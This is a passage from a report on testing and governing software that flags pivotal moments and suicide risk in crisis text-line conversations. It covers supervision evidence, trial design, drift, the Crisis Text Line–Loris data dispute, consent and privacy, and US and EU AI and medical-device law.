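A flag can help the texter only if someone acts on it before the counsellor replies, which is usually within two minutes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a service could show flags to the counsellor, use them to call in a supervisor, or save the flagged moments for the counsellor and supervisor to discuss afterwards.

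| | Flag to the counsellor | Flag to the supervisor | Review after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The counsellor | The supervisor decides whether to step in, and the counsellor replies unless the supervisor takes over | The counsellor and a supervisor or trainer, together |
| Time available | Until the counsellor replies | The same, minus the time it takes to read the conversation | Days |
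| If nobody responds | The conversation continues as it would have without the flag | The counsellor replies without advice | The counsellor may repeat the mistake with a later texter |
| Closest evidence | Warnings shown to people arguing on Reddit | Live supervision of trainee therapists | Feedback to trainee therapists on recorded sessions |

An unanswered flag does no direct harm unless someone is waiting for someone else to act, which could easily happen with flags to supervisors. If the counsellor's screen shows that a supervisor has received a flag, the counsellor may wait for advice before replying while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. The screen should therefore mention the supervisor only once they have opened the conversation, and the counsellor should stay responsible for replying until the supervisor takes over. Risk alarms need a stricter rule because the danger doesn't pass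 when the counsellor replies. If one supervisor doesn't open an alarm within a set time, the software should send it to another.

A flag to the counsellor requires no handover, but it leaves a volunteer who may be worried to work out a reply alone. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes interviews with Crisis Text Line volunteers, some of whom used ChatGPT to look for ways to respond. One had pasted in parts of real conversations. The service's code of conduct now forbids this, but a flag could make it more tempting. A button beside the flag could let the counsellor send that part of the conversation to a supervisor, so supervisors would receive only the flags on which a counsellor wanted advice.

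### Live supervision by earpiece and screen

Trainers of therapists have long supervised live sessions. In the "bug-in-the-ear" method, the supervisor watches through a one-way mirror and speaks to the trainee through an earpiece. Klitzke and Lombardo (1991), in *A "Bug-in-the-Eye" Can Be Better*, considered this disruptive and suitable only for well-timed messages of three or four words, and proposed showing the advice on a screen instead. In a modern version, described in Veeva's *Acceptance and efficacy of live supervision*, the supervisor watches by webcam and types advice, which the therapist reads on a second monitor when ready. This suits text counselling well because the counsellor is already reading a screen and the texter can't see the supervisor's note.

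The evidence that live advice works better than later advice is weak. Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, randomly assigned 23 trainees to typed live supervision or to supervision based on session videos. Raters who didn't know which kind each trainee had received judged the live group more competent and its relationships with patients better. Both differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for the first session, so the live group may have started out better. Patients did equally well in both groups, but with only 42 patients, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations.

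*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 studies, reports similar results. Across three comparisons, therapists with supervision were 0.95 standard deviations more competent than therapists without it. The difference between one form of supervision and another was only 0.12, with a plausible range of −0.54 to 0.78. The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

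These results apply only loosely to crisis volunteers. Schreyer and colleagues excluded studies of lay counsellors, and the trial that Veeva lists appears to have excluded patients with suicidal tendencies. Supervisors in that trial also watched a whole therapy session live, while a supervisor at a crisis service may have 20 conversations open at once.

Some direct evidence supports giving feedback after the session. *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* reports a randomised trial in which 67 trainees treated 114 patients for depression. Trainees who received feedback on their competence during the treatment improved more than those who did not. Because people gave the feedback, the trial supports reviewing sessions but not using software to choose which moments to review.

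Reviews are a good place to begin because they don't make a texter wait, and advice given later has so far done about as well as live advice. Flags to counsellors could come next if tests go well. Flags sent straight to supervisors are the hardest to justify because they take attention from other conversations.

### Deciding together at Sahar

At Sahar, an Israeli chatline with 400 volunteers, the volunteer and an on-call supervisor decide together during the chat whether to involve the police or child protection, according to Levi-Belz and colleagues. The supervisor is a licensed mental health professional.

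There is rarely time for such a discussion at a pivotal moment, but it would suit a risk alarm because the volunteer can keep talking to the person in the meantime. The alarm would start the discussion, but the two people having it would still make the decision.

A service that copies this procedure also needs a rule for when the volunteer and the supervisor disagree. Suppose each would recognise 80% of people in imminent danger and wrongly see such danger in 5% of the others. If their judgements were independent and both had to agree, they would escalate for 64% of those in danger and 0.25% of the rest. If either could escalate alone, the figures would be 96% and almost 10%. People who discuss a case don't judge it independently, so the real difference between the two rules would be smaller. Still, requiring agreement will miss more people in danger than letting either escalate alone, though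 it will send the police to fewer people who don't need them.

### What human oversight needs

A service's claim that a human makes the final decision is meaningful only if that person has time to think, the authority to overrule the software, knowledge of its errors, and few enough other tasks to pay attention.

How much time a counsellor has to consider a flag depends partly on the tool's design. A flag that appears when the texter's message arrives gives the counsellor longer than one that appears when the reply is half written. The time available also depends on management, because a counsellor who has to meet a target for fast replies can't safely pause.

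Counsellors should have the authority to disregard a flag without justifying it, and the supervisor on duty should be able to switch flags off for a shift if they are getting in the way. Counsellors should also practise with past conversations in which the software was wrong, including both false alarms and messages about suicidal danger that it did not flag.

Workload may be the hardest condition to meet. Leaders of nearly three quarters of 988 centres report being understaffed, according to Psychiatric News' *988 call centers report staffing recruitment challenges*. The survey behind this figure, *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (2026), warns that continued shortages could harm staff wellbeing and service quality. A service shouldn't send flags to supervisors if it can't spare people to read them. A service with employees who do nothing but clinical supervision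 would be a much better place to start. Centerstone, a 988 provider, has such employees, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls*.

A service can check whether oversight is working by counting how often counsellors disregard flags and having experts judge a sample of those decisions. If counsellors follow every flag, or none, they probably aren't considering each one.

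### Flags as surveillance

Software already monitors some crisis workers. At Centerstone, it analyses calls to measure how long the staff member takes to ask the first question about risk and how much of the time the caller speaks. Flags would add a record of the moments when a counsellor's reply supposedly mattered most, how long the counsellor took to write it, and whether the forecast then improved. A manager could turn that record into a score for each counsellor within minutes.

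Flagged moments would be a bad basis for scoring counsellors. At 1.4 flags per conversation, a counsellor would have about 70 flagged moments in 50 conversations. If the forecast is equally likely to rise or fall after a typical reply, chance alone could put an ordinary counsellor's success rate anywhere from 38% to 62%. Counsellors who knew about the score would also have a reason to choose replies that improve the forecast, for example by putting off a question about suicide.

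For a study of 988 counsellors in Missouri, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis interviewed 21 counsellors and seven managers about the new performance measures that came with 988. Schoenherr (2026), in *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment*, reports that counsellors sometimes went over the recommended call length or adapted a safety plan because the standard didn't fit the caller. Theresa Anasti, who led the study, described this as counsellors adapting their expertise to callers' needs, not necessarily breaking rules. The researchers found that transparent management helped keep morale strong.

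None of these measures was a pivotal flag, and the interviews don't show whether callers benefited when counsellors departed from the standard. But the study suggests that a service's dashboard shouldn't count a disregarded flag as a fault. If it does, counsellors will follow flags to protect themselves, and the service will lose the judgement it relied on to catch the software's mistakes.

The simplest safeguard is to keep flags out of individual performance reviews and to tell counsellors this before flagging begins. Counsellors could see their own flagged moments and choose which to discuss, while managers would see only totals for the whole service.

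The service can't promise that nobody will ever look at the individual records, though. SAMHSA, the US agency that oversees 988, wants the organisation running the network to review serious events, including suicides and suicide attempts by people who had contacted 988. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* requires these reviews to look for contributing factors and ways to improve the system. Records of what a flag showed and who saw it could be important evidence. Counsellors are more likely to accept this use of the records if the service keeps such reviews separate from routine ranking and examines the software as critically as it does the counsellor.

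### Predictions about volunteers

The same problem is more serious when forecasting which volunteers will improve, because the forecast is about the person and not just one reply. Nguyen and colleagues want further tests before their 2026 method informs any real decision. After that, they envisage services using it to give extra training and supervision to volunteers who stay but aren't on track to improve through experience alone.

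The prediction shouldn't affect a volunteer's standing, such as whether they may continue, which shifts they get or whether they can become a mentor. Its accuracy is limited, and it forecasts change in skill rather than level of skill, so a volunteer who starts out excellent and slips slightly could count as "non-improved" while still being better than most.

The study was also limited to counsellors who reached 125 conversations. A service would make the forecast after 50, and about half of the volunteers who reach 50 never reach 125. Nobody knows whether the method works for those who stop earlier, and they may be the ones who most need support.

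Even an offer of coaching can affect whether a volunteer improves. A volunteer who learns that they were forecast not to improve might give up. If the coaching works, they will improve and the original forecast will look wrong. To find out whether the forecast is useful, a service could offer coaching to a random half of the volunteers with poor forecasts and a random half of those with good ones. If coaching helped both groups equally, the service wouldn't need the forecast and could offer coaching to as many volunteers as it could afford.

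### Running the software silently

Crisis-sector guidance so far helps more with deciding whether to test a tool than with designing the test. Tacklit's *AI in Crisis Helplines* (2026), an account of an industry panel by a company that sells software to mental health services, proposes asking whether the person seeking help deals with the AI directly, whether humans supervise it, and how severe the person's condition is. A flag does well on the first two questions but badly on the third. A charter by UK counselling bodies, NCPS's *2025 Shared AI Charter for UK Counselling and Psychotherapy Organisations* (2025), puts clients' wellbeing first. SAMHSA must approve every use of AI by the organisation that runs 988. None of this guidance specifies how many conversations to test or what would count as failure.

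In the first stage of testing, the software should score live conversations for several weeks without showing anyone the results. The service could then check how many scores were ready before the counsellor replied, how often the same moment got similar scores when scored twice, and whether forecasts matched how conversations ended.

A silent run would also reveal problems that tests on old transcripts can't. Crisis Text Line removed names and other identifying details before the Cornell researchers received the data, but live messages still contain them. A name that wasn't in the training data might affect the forecaster's output, so the service would need to either remove such details instantly or retrain the models.

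The silent run should include a count of emergencies in which the software showed nothing unusual. Crisis Text Line involves emergency services in at most about 40 conversations a day. A service with 100 conversations a day might have at most one such case a day, so it would need months to collect enough of them.

Recording pivotal scores without acting on them is acceptable because their benefit is unproven and the normal safeguards stay in place. Doing the same with a risk alarm is harder to defend. If the software records that someone may be in danger and nobody looks until the following week, the service will have ignored a warning. A clinician should check risk alarms on the same day, or the service should test them only on past conversations until it is ready to act on them.

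### Comparing the score with expert judgement

Levi-Belz and colleagues provide a good model for the second stage. To check the volunteers' labels at Sahar, three psychologists who specialise in suicide prevention reviewed 200 chats without suicidal content, 200 with general suicide risk and 200 with imminent risk. They did not know how the volunteers had classified the chats. Agreement between the volunteers and the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.731, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, this corresponds to agreement on about 82% of chats.

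To rate pivotal moments, the experts should read each conversation only as far as the texter's latest message, because knowing how it ended would make it hard to judge the moment without hindsight. They should rate how much the next reply matters and, separately, how much danger the texter is in. The sample should include ordinary moments as well as those with the highest and lowest scores.

At least two experts should rate every moment, because we can't reasonably expect the software to agree with experts who disagree with each other. The sample also has to be much larger than the 20 pairs in the Cornell study. With 400 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. A service could do this more easily than outside researchers, because its supervisors already read these conversations.

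However, the experts' ratings wouldn't be definitive. Levi-Belz and colleagues point out that volunteers label a chat while they are talking to someone, whereas experts read it later without that pressure. A volunteer with two chats open might miss a reply that an expert would consider obvious.

### Checking groups, languages and dialects

Nguyen and colleagues report only their forecaster's overall accuracy, which can hide poor accuracy for some groups of texters. The forecaster may be less accurate for people whose way of writing was rare in the training data. It also needs separate testing in Spanish, because the model behind it, RoBERTa-large, learned mainly from English text.

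One useful test is to rewrite a message in another dialect, have speakers of that dialect confirm that the meaning is the same, and score both versions. A large difference would mean the software was reacting to how people write rather than what they need. The service should also compare forecasts with how conversations actually ended in each group of texters. Texters with different problems may have different numbers of pivotal moments, so the service shouldn't aim for equal numbers of flags across groups.

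Estimating a 28% rate of disengagement to within three percentage points takes about 860 conversations. Crisis Text Line would need three weeks to collect that many from a group that makes up 1% of its texters. If the service learns a texter's age or ethnicity only from the survey afterwards, collecting enough conversations will take several times longer, and most of the texters who left early will be missing from the sample.

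### Randomising the flags

The next step is a live pilot with a few experienced counsellors and a supervisor who has time to watch closely. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, is meant for this stage. It covers how people used the system, how often they disagreed with it, what errors and harms occurred, and how users' behaviour changed as they got used to it. Because the guideline is only for reporting, a service still has to choose its own safety limits.

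A large randomised trial makes sense only after that. Showing flags at a random half of high-scoring moments is efficient, but counsellors may learn from the flags they see and take more care at the other moments. Schreyer and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a trial that randomised patients instead of therapists. Therapists may have applied what they learned in supervision to patients in the comparison group, which would hide some of the benefit. Randomising by counsellor largely avoids this problem.

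Randomising whole shifts is better when flags go to supervisors. A supervisor who attends to a flagged conversation has less time for the others, so the trial has to measure outcomes for every texter on the shift. A trial that measured only the flagged conversations could show a benefit but miss that other texters were worse off as a result.

A large service could run such a trial fairly quickly. If flags reduced disengagement from 28% to 26%, a trial would need about 7,700 independent conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But conversations with the same counsellor are somewhat alike. If each counsellor had 50 conversations, and differences between counsellors accounted for 1% of the variation, each group would need about 11,500 conversations, or 230 counsellors. Crisis Text Line handles that many conversations in less than a week, although an average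 counsellor takes three months to reach 50.

### What to measure, and when to stop

A test can't measure only disengagement, because flags could keep texters talking without helping them. Texters could also rate their distress before and after the conversation, as people who contact the Dutch helpline do. The service would have to interpret survey answers carefully, because flags could change who responds. If 200 texters answer a survey and 180 of them found the counsellor helpful, the approval rate is 90%. If flags then persuade 20 more people to stay and answer, and ten of them found the counsellor helpful, the rate falls to 86%, even though nobody is worse off. A short follow-up message to everyone, including those who left, would give a fairer comparison.

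Waiting time matters both during the conversation and in the queue. If flags lengthen a 45-minute conversation by three minutes, a service already at full capacity can answer about 6% fewer people. GAO notes a federal goal for local 988 centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats, so a loss of this size could cause a centre to miss it.

Missed emergencies are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. A service could define one as a conversation in which blinded reviewers see signs of imminent danger but the counsellor neither assessed the risk nor told a supervisor. If flags doubled the rate from one in 2,000 conversations to one in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase, roughly four times as many as for disengagement. A trial could easily show a clear improvement in disengagement without reliably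 showing whether flags lead to more missed emergencies.

The service therefore can't wait for a statistically significant increase in harm. Independent clinicians should review each missed emergency as it happens and have the power to pause the trial. A single case of a counsellor skipping a safety assessment because no flag had appeared would be enough to pause it, as would a technical fault that hid a risk alarm or delayed a texter's message.

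For more common outcomes, the service should set numerical limits before the trial begins, such as the longest acceptable increase in waiting time. It should also decide how often to check the results. Checking accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference when there is none. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. It is sensible to require much stronger evidence to stop early for success than to stop for harm.

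### When flags change the conversations

Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the models will keep working. The Cornell models were trained on conversations from 2015 to 2020, and texters, their problems and counsellors' training have changed since then. Small changes in wording can matter too, because the disengagement labels depend partly on standard phrases that counsellors use when a texter has gone silent. If the service rewrote those phrases, the measured rate of disengagement could fall overnight even if no more texters stayed to the end. A mismatch like this between a model and the world, whether gradual or sudden, is called drift.

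Flags would also cause drift. Suppose the forecaster correctly gives texters at certain moments a 50% chance of leaving, and flags then help counsellors reduce it to 40%. The 50% forecast is now too high because the flags worked. If the service retrains the simulator on the new, more careful replies, the ten simulated replies may become more alike. That would lower the pivotal scores, and flags may disappear from moments where they were helping. If counsellors had come to depend on them, more texters would leave again.

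The response-time check would also stop working. Slower replies at high-scoring moments counted as evidence in the Cornell study because the counsellors never saw a score. Counsellors who see a flag may slow down because of it, even if the software placed it at random. The service should repeat this check on current conversations during the silent run, because it can't do so properly later.

To check whether flags still help after the trial, the service could keep withholding a small random share of them. If Crisis Text Line flagged the top tenth of moments, it would have about 5,700 flags a day, and withholding 5% would leave 287 high-scoring moments unflagged each day. The service could compare these with flagged moments, though counsellors would carry habits between the two. Having a few counsellors work without flags for a month at a time would give a cleaner comparison. The service should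 never withhold risk alarms in this way.

Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing these comparisons and switching the system off if necessary. Neville argues that crisis services' policies on automation should be clear, public and accountable. For flags, such a policy could name the person in charge, the results that would lead them to withdraw the tool, and the date of the next check. Any new version of the forecaster or simulator should repeat the silent run before a counsellor sees its flags.

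## Consent, privacy and the law

The Cornell models were trained on messages from people seeking help. The texters hadn't volunteered for research, and few are likely to have read the terms that allowed it. An earlier dispute over Crisis Text Line's data shows how people may react when they learn of a use they didn't expect.

### The Loris dispute

On 28 January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had been sharing conversation data with its for-profit spin-off, Loris.ai, which made software to help customer service staff handle difficult conversations. Silicon Republic, summarising the investigation, reported that Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, that Loris had pledged to share some of its revenue in return for the data, and that the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half.

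The data were transcripts without names or other identifying details. Texters had agreed to the sharing only in a legal sense, because before each conversation they received a link to terms of service that allowed it. *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024) quotes a 2016 page for researchers on which the service promised never to share data for commercial use. That promise had disappeared from the site by late July 2017. Loris was founded that November and received a licence to use the transcripts in January 2018.

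Critics objected mainly to the commercial purpose of the data sharing. According to Popular Science, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, distinguished between using such data to help other people and commercialising it, which she said seemed to cross an ethical line. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks whether readers would keep texting if a reply told them that their conversation would help a subsidiary build a customer support tool. Reierson, a former volunteer, adds that the transcripts also contain the counsellors' words and that counsellors hadn't given informed consent either.

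Crisis Text Line initially defended the arrangement in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. It said that Loris was the only for-profit company to have received such data, that the data didn't identify anyone, and that the company would make customer support more empathetic. It also cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, and from a 2019 paper about its data sharing. Both endorsements are weak. The privacy group said the service had taken its words out of context, according to The Verge Today. Reierson points out that staff and advisers of the service co-wrote the paper, and that it doesn't mention Loris.

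The defence also did not address the critics' main objection, which was about consent. A texter might have refused to let a company use their transcript even if nobody could ever trace it to them.

The fullest account of the decision comes from danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member, in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The board was worried about money (the service's income in 2017 was $2.6 million, according to Mashable) and had refused offers to buy the data outright. Some directors hoped that a stake in Loris would eventually help to fund the crisis work. The idea appealed to boyd because teaching more people these skills might reduce the need for a crisis line. boyd voted in favour, but writes that with hindsight the vote would have been different.

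On 31 January, three days after the story appeared, the service ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, had asked the service that day to stop the sharing. In March, Carr wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. Reierson describes his letter as a request to investigate the service's consent practices.

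The service's current *Privacy Policy* (2026) begins with a short summary in plain language, but it wouldn't prevent a similar deal, because it lets the service share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason". Anyone who starts a conversation agrees to the policy. The service keeps identifying information for up to seven years and anonymised data indefinitely. Texters can send the word DELETE to have their transcripts removed, but the service can't take back anonymised data it has already shared.

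### Why consent is hard to give in a crisis

To consent, a person has to understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Crisis Text Line's privacy policy is roughly 2,500 words and takes about ten minutes to read, while texters at high risk wait less than a minute for a counsellor. boyd writes that nobody in crisis reads such documents and that terms of service are not consent. Texters who refuse the policy can't use the service. Nearly half of texters are minors. Crisis Text Line says that, as a non-profit, it is exempt from the main US law on collecting data online from children under 13.

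A longer consent process could do harm, since each extra step before the first reply gives texters another chance to give up. boyd also argues that consent sometimes has to yield to other values, as when the service contacts emergency services for someone in imminent danger who hasn't agreed to it. That argument is strong when the aim is to save the texter's life, but it is much weaker for research and doesn't support developing customer service software.

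One solution would be to ask for consent to research after the conversation, when the texter is calmer. But texters who left early would rarely answer, so the dataset would contain almost no early departures, and a model can't learn to predict disengagement without them.

US law required little more than the service did. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mainly binds insurers and the providers that exchange electronic claims with them, so it probably doesn't cover a service that bills nobody. Reierson notes that the law doesn't generally require consent for research on data that a non-profit or private company holds, and that ethics boards may waive consent when the data are de-identified.

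### What de-identification removes and what it leaves

Crisis Text Line's software removes names, addresses, cities, postcodes, phone numbers, email addresses, links and social media handles. The service says it designed the software to remove too much rather than too little. But the software has to leave the texter's story, or the transcript would be useless. A transcript might describe a 16-year-old swimmer whose coach died in March and whose twin has just joined the army. A classmate could probably tell who wrote it, even though a stranger couldn't. The times of the messages, which the Cornell researchers needed for their analysis, would make this easier for anyone who knew when a friend had been texting.

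If 1.5 million conversations each contained two identifying details, and the software missed only one detail in every thousand, 3,000 would still remain. boyd acknowledges that someone might be able to re-identify texters, and says this is why researchers get only limited access, under contracts that forbid them to try. Those contracts wouldn't restrain someone who stole the data.

A simulator fine-tuned on 10,000 crisis conversations is itself sensitive, because language models sometimes memorise unusual passages from their training data and reproduce them.

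### How the Cornell researchers handled the data, and what it cost

For both studies, Crisis Text Line removed identifying details before the researchers received the conversations, and Cornell's ethics board approved the research. Only the authors had access. They ran every model on internal servers, sent nothing to outside AI companies and paraphrased the examples they published. After the 2025 analysis, Nguyen and colleagues also removed its outputs from the servers, presumably including the trained models.

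These precautions seem right for such data, but they limited the research. The models were small, and even so, the reinforcement learning in the 2026 study took about two days on three graphics cards. Nguyen and colleagues also considered looking for difficult moments with a standard scheme for coding what counsellors and clients say. Privacy was one of two obstacles, because the language models that recent research uses for this coding run on other companies' computers. (The other was that nobody had labelled their data by hand, so they couldn't have checked the results.)

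A more serious drawback is that almost nobody else can check the findings, because the researchers can't share the data even in redacted form. If they deleted the trained models, an auditor couldn't examine the forecaster either.

Crisis Text Line had a partial solution from 2016, when it began letting outside researchers apply to work on de-identified conversations in a controlled environment called an enclave. According to Reierson, the service shut the enclave in September 2017 and switched to a closed research model. A new enclave would let a second team train its own forecaster and repeat the Cornell tests without removing any transcripts.

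### What to tell a texter when software reads along

Live analysis needs a separate justification from research. Researchers work on old conversations with the names removed, and cannot change how those conversations went. Live analysis uses the original message, names included, and may change the reply the texter gets. But it might also benefit the texter, and the message need never leave the service's computers. A person could reasonably accept either use and refuse the other.

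The current policy mentions automated triage. It also allows staff and contractors to use texters' information to support them and to analyse and improve the service, which may be broad enough to cover flags. But it doesn't tell texters that software might forecast, message by message, whether they are about to leave the conversation.

The first automatic message could say in two sentences that a trained person writes every reply and that software flags moments that need extra care. Mentioning the person matters because some texters already suspect that they are talking to a machine. A link could explain the rest, including that a flag can't automatically alert the police. Texters could also send a codeword to switch flags off, as they already can to delete their data.

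Letting texters switch off risk alarms is harder to justify because, while some would do so for privacy, others would do so to hide a suicide plan. A service that already contacts emergency services without consent in extreme cases could defend keeping the alarms on, provided it says so openly.

It is unknown how many texters would leave, or write less freely, after such a notice. A service could find out by sending two versions of the message to random halves of its texters and comparing how many reply. If many people left after a truthful notice, the service would have good reason to doubt whether the flags were worth having.

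The service also has to decide which data to keep. Storing a risk score adds a judgement about the person to the transcript of what they wrote. Crisis Text Line may disclose identifying information in response to a subpoena, so a score linked to a phone number could end up in a court case. Deleting scores from routine conversations after a few weeks would reduce that risk.

### Illinois

The US law most directly relevant to flags is the Illinois act on AI in therapy, which took effect on 1 August 2025. Legislators passed it almost unanimously, partly in response to reports of chatbots giving harmful advice (Silverboard and Santana, 2025, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*). Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

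Under *Public Act 104-0054*, a licensed professional may not allow AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, to communicate therapeutically with clients, or to "detect emotions or mental states". AI may generate treatment recommendations if the professional reviews and approves them. There is no such exception for detecting emotions or mental states, so human review wouldn't make that detection lawful.

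The act doesn't define "mental states". A risk alarm that estimates suicidal intent very likely detects one, and software that rates the mood of each message detects emotions almost by definition. It is less clear whether a pivotal flag detects either. The service could argue that its forecaster predicts whether the texter will leave the conversation, which is an action rather than a state of mind. The regulator could reply that the forecaster can only predict this by picking up frustration or hopelessness in the texter's words. The service couldn't easily claim that the forecaster isn't AI, because the act uses a definition from the Illinois Human Rights Act that includes systems that generate predictions.

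However, these restrictions apply only to licensed professionals, and Crisis Text Line volunteers don't need a licence. The act separately forbids anyone without a licence from providing therapy, which it defines as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. In its *Terms of Service* (2024), Crisis Text Line says it doesn't offer a substitute for therapy. A regulator might still decide that calming someone in distress improves their mental health, but that reading would make volunteer crisis counselling illegal in Illinois with or without AI, which legislators can hardly have intended.

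The act exempts peer support, but defines it as support from people who have had a mental health condition or recovered from substance use. Many volunteers may not meet that definition.

The act therefore probably doesn't cover a flag shown to a volunteer, but it might cover the same flag shown to a supervisor with an Illinois social work licence. This is odd, because the supervisor is better qualified to judge the flag. If the act did apply, reviewing old conversations might be lawful, because professionals may use AI to find trends in anonymised data. A live flag would be much harder to defend, because it uses messages that aren't anonymised and is meant to influence the next reply.

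The act also requires that, when a session is recorded or transcribed, the client receive written notice of the AI's specific purpose and explicitly agree to it. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count. Every text conversation produces its own transcript, so a service bound by this rule couldn't treat starting a conversation as consent.

### Other US states

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, is the law most similar to the Illinois act. It restricts mental health professionals to administrative uses of AI and bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional care. As in Illinois, whether the law covers flagging depends on whether a volunteer's work counts as professional care, which seems unlikely.

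Most of the other state laws from that year concern chatbots. Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and restricts what companies may do with users' data. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Neither law would cover flagging turning points, because the texter never converses with the software. However, referrals under the California law may increase the number of people who text crisis lines.

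Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, is broader and requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with a service or treatment. But the law defines health care services as those that licensed, registered or certified people provide, so it probably doesn't apply to a volunteer. It is less clear whether it applies when a licensed supervisor takes over the conversation.

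### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or other condition. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
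2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

A flag shown to a volunteer fails the third condition, because a volunteer is generally not acting as a health care professional. A flag shown to a licensed supervisor might meet the third but would have trouble meeting the fourth, because it is based on the spread of ten forecasts, and the supervisor has less than two minutes and no way to check whether the forecasts are right.

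A flag that fails these conditions is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and predicting whether someone will stop texting doesn't obviously qualify. Much depends on how the maker describes the flag. One sold as a way to keep conversations going is less likely to count as a device than one advertised for preventing suicide. A risk alarm is more likely to count because it estimates a danger to the person's health, and an alarm shown to volunteers couldn't use the exclusion either. The statute doesn't mention crisis lines, so a service planning to use either tool should ask the FDA before launching it.

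### The European Union

The EU's AI Act matters for services such as 113 in the Netherlands and krisenchat in Germany, although Crisis Text Line doesn't offer counselling outside the United States. The act imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category, as worded on SpringLex, covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", help to dispatch emergency responders, or triage emergency patients.

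The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists two tools close to crisis work as high-risk under the EU AI Act. One helps emergency call-takers by listening for signs of a life-threatening situation. The other is a chatbot that assesses how urgent each contact with an emergency mental health service is. Software that only transcribes calls is not classed as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting them, and they won't be binding even once adopted.

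A suicide-risk alarm closely resembles the first example, where the Commission treats the tool as high-risk even though a person takes the call. A pivotal flag is different because it estimates how much the reply matters, not how urgent the case is. It is more likely to count as high-risk if it goes to supervisors, because a supervisor who has twenty conversations open and reads the flagged ones first is using the flags for triage, whatever the developer calls them. The category also refers to emergency calls, and it is unclear from the text whether a message to a crisis line is one.

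Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence decisions are exempt. A flagging system would probably not qualify, since its purpose is to influence the counsellor. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting an individual's behaviour can count as profiling.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition are less of a problem because they cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The act's recital on the subject, which DATUREX reproduces, gives facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice as examples. The words of a text message are not biometric data, so a flag based only on words should fall outside the definition. It could fall within the definition if a developer added typing rhythm or adapted it to analyse voices on a phone line. The Illinois act is not limited to biometric data, so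 software that infers sadness from a text message could break it without counting as emotion recognition in the EU.

Using flags to judge staff could create a separate obligation, because systems that evaluate workers' performance are also high-risk under the act. That category would probably include a tool that ranked paid counsellors by their flagged moments or predicted which of them would improve. It is unclear whether it would include a tool used to assess volunteers, since the act refers to "work-related relationships".

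The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, delaying most high-risk rules. The dates below follow the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Applies from | Rules | Possible effect on a crisis service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices | The service may not infer its staff's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons |
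| 2 August 2026 | Transparency | The service must tell people if a chatbot answers them or if it uses emotion recognition; a text-only flag probably involves neither |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, including emergency triage and the evaluation of workers | Risk alarms, and possibly flags, would need risk management, human oversight and notice to texters |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Alarms that make a clinical assessment could fall under these rules |

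European services can't wait until 2027 to tell texters about the software. Messages about suicidal thoughts are health data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. A service needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. It must also tell people what it uses their data for, including live flagging, even if the AI Act doesn't cover that use.
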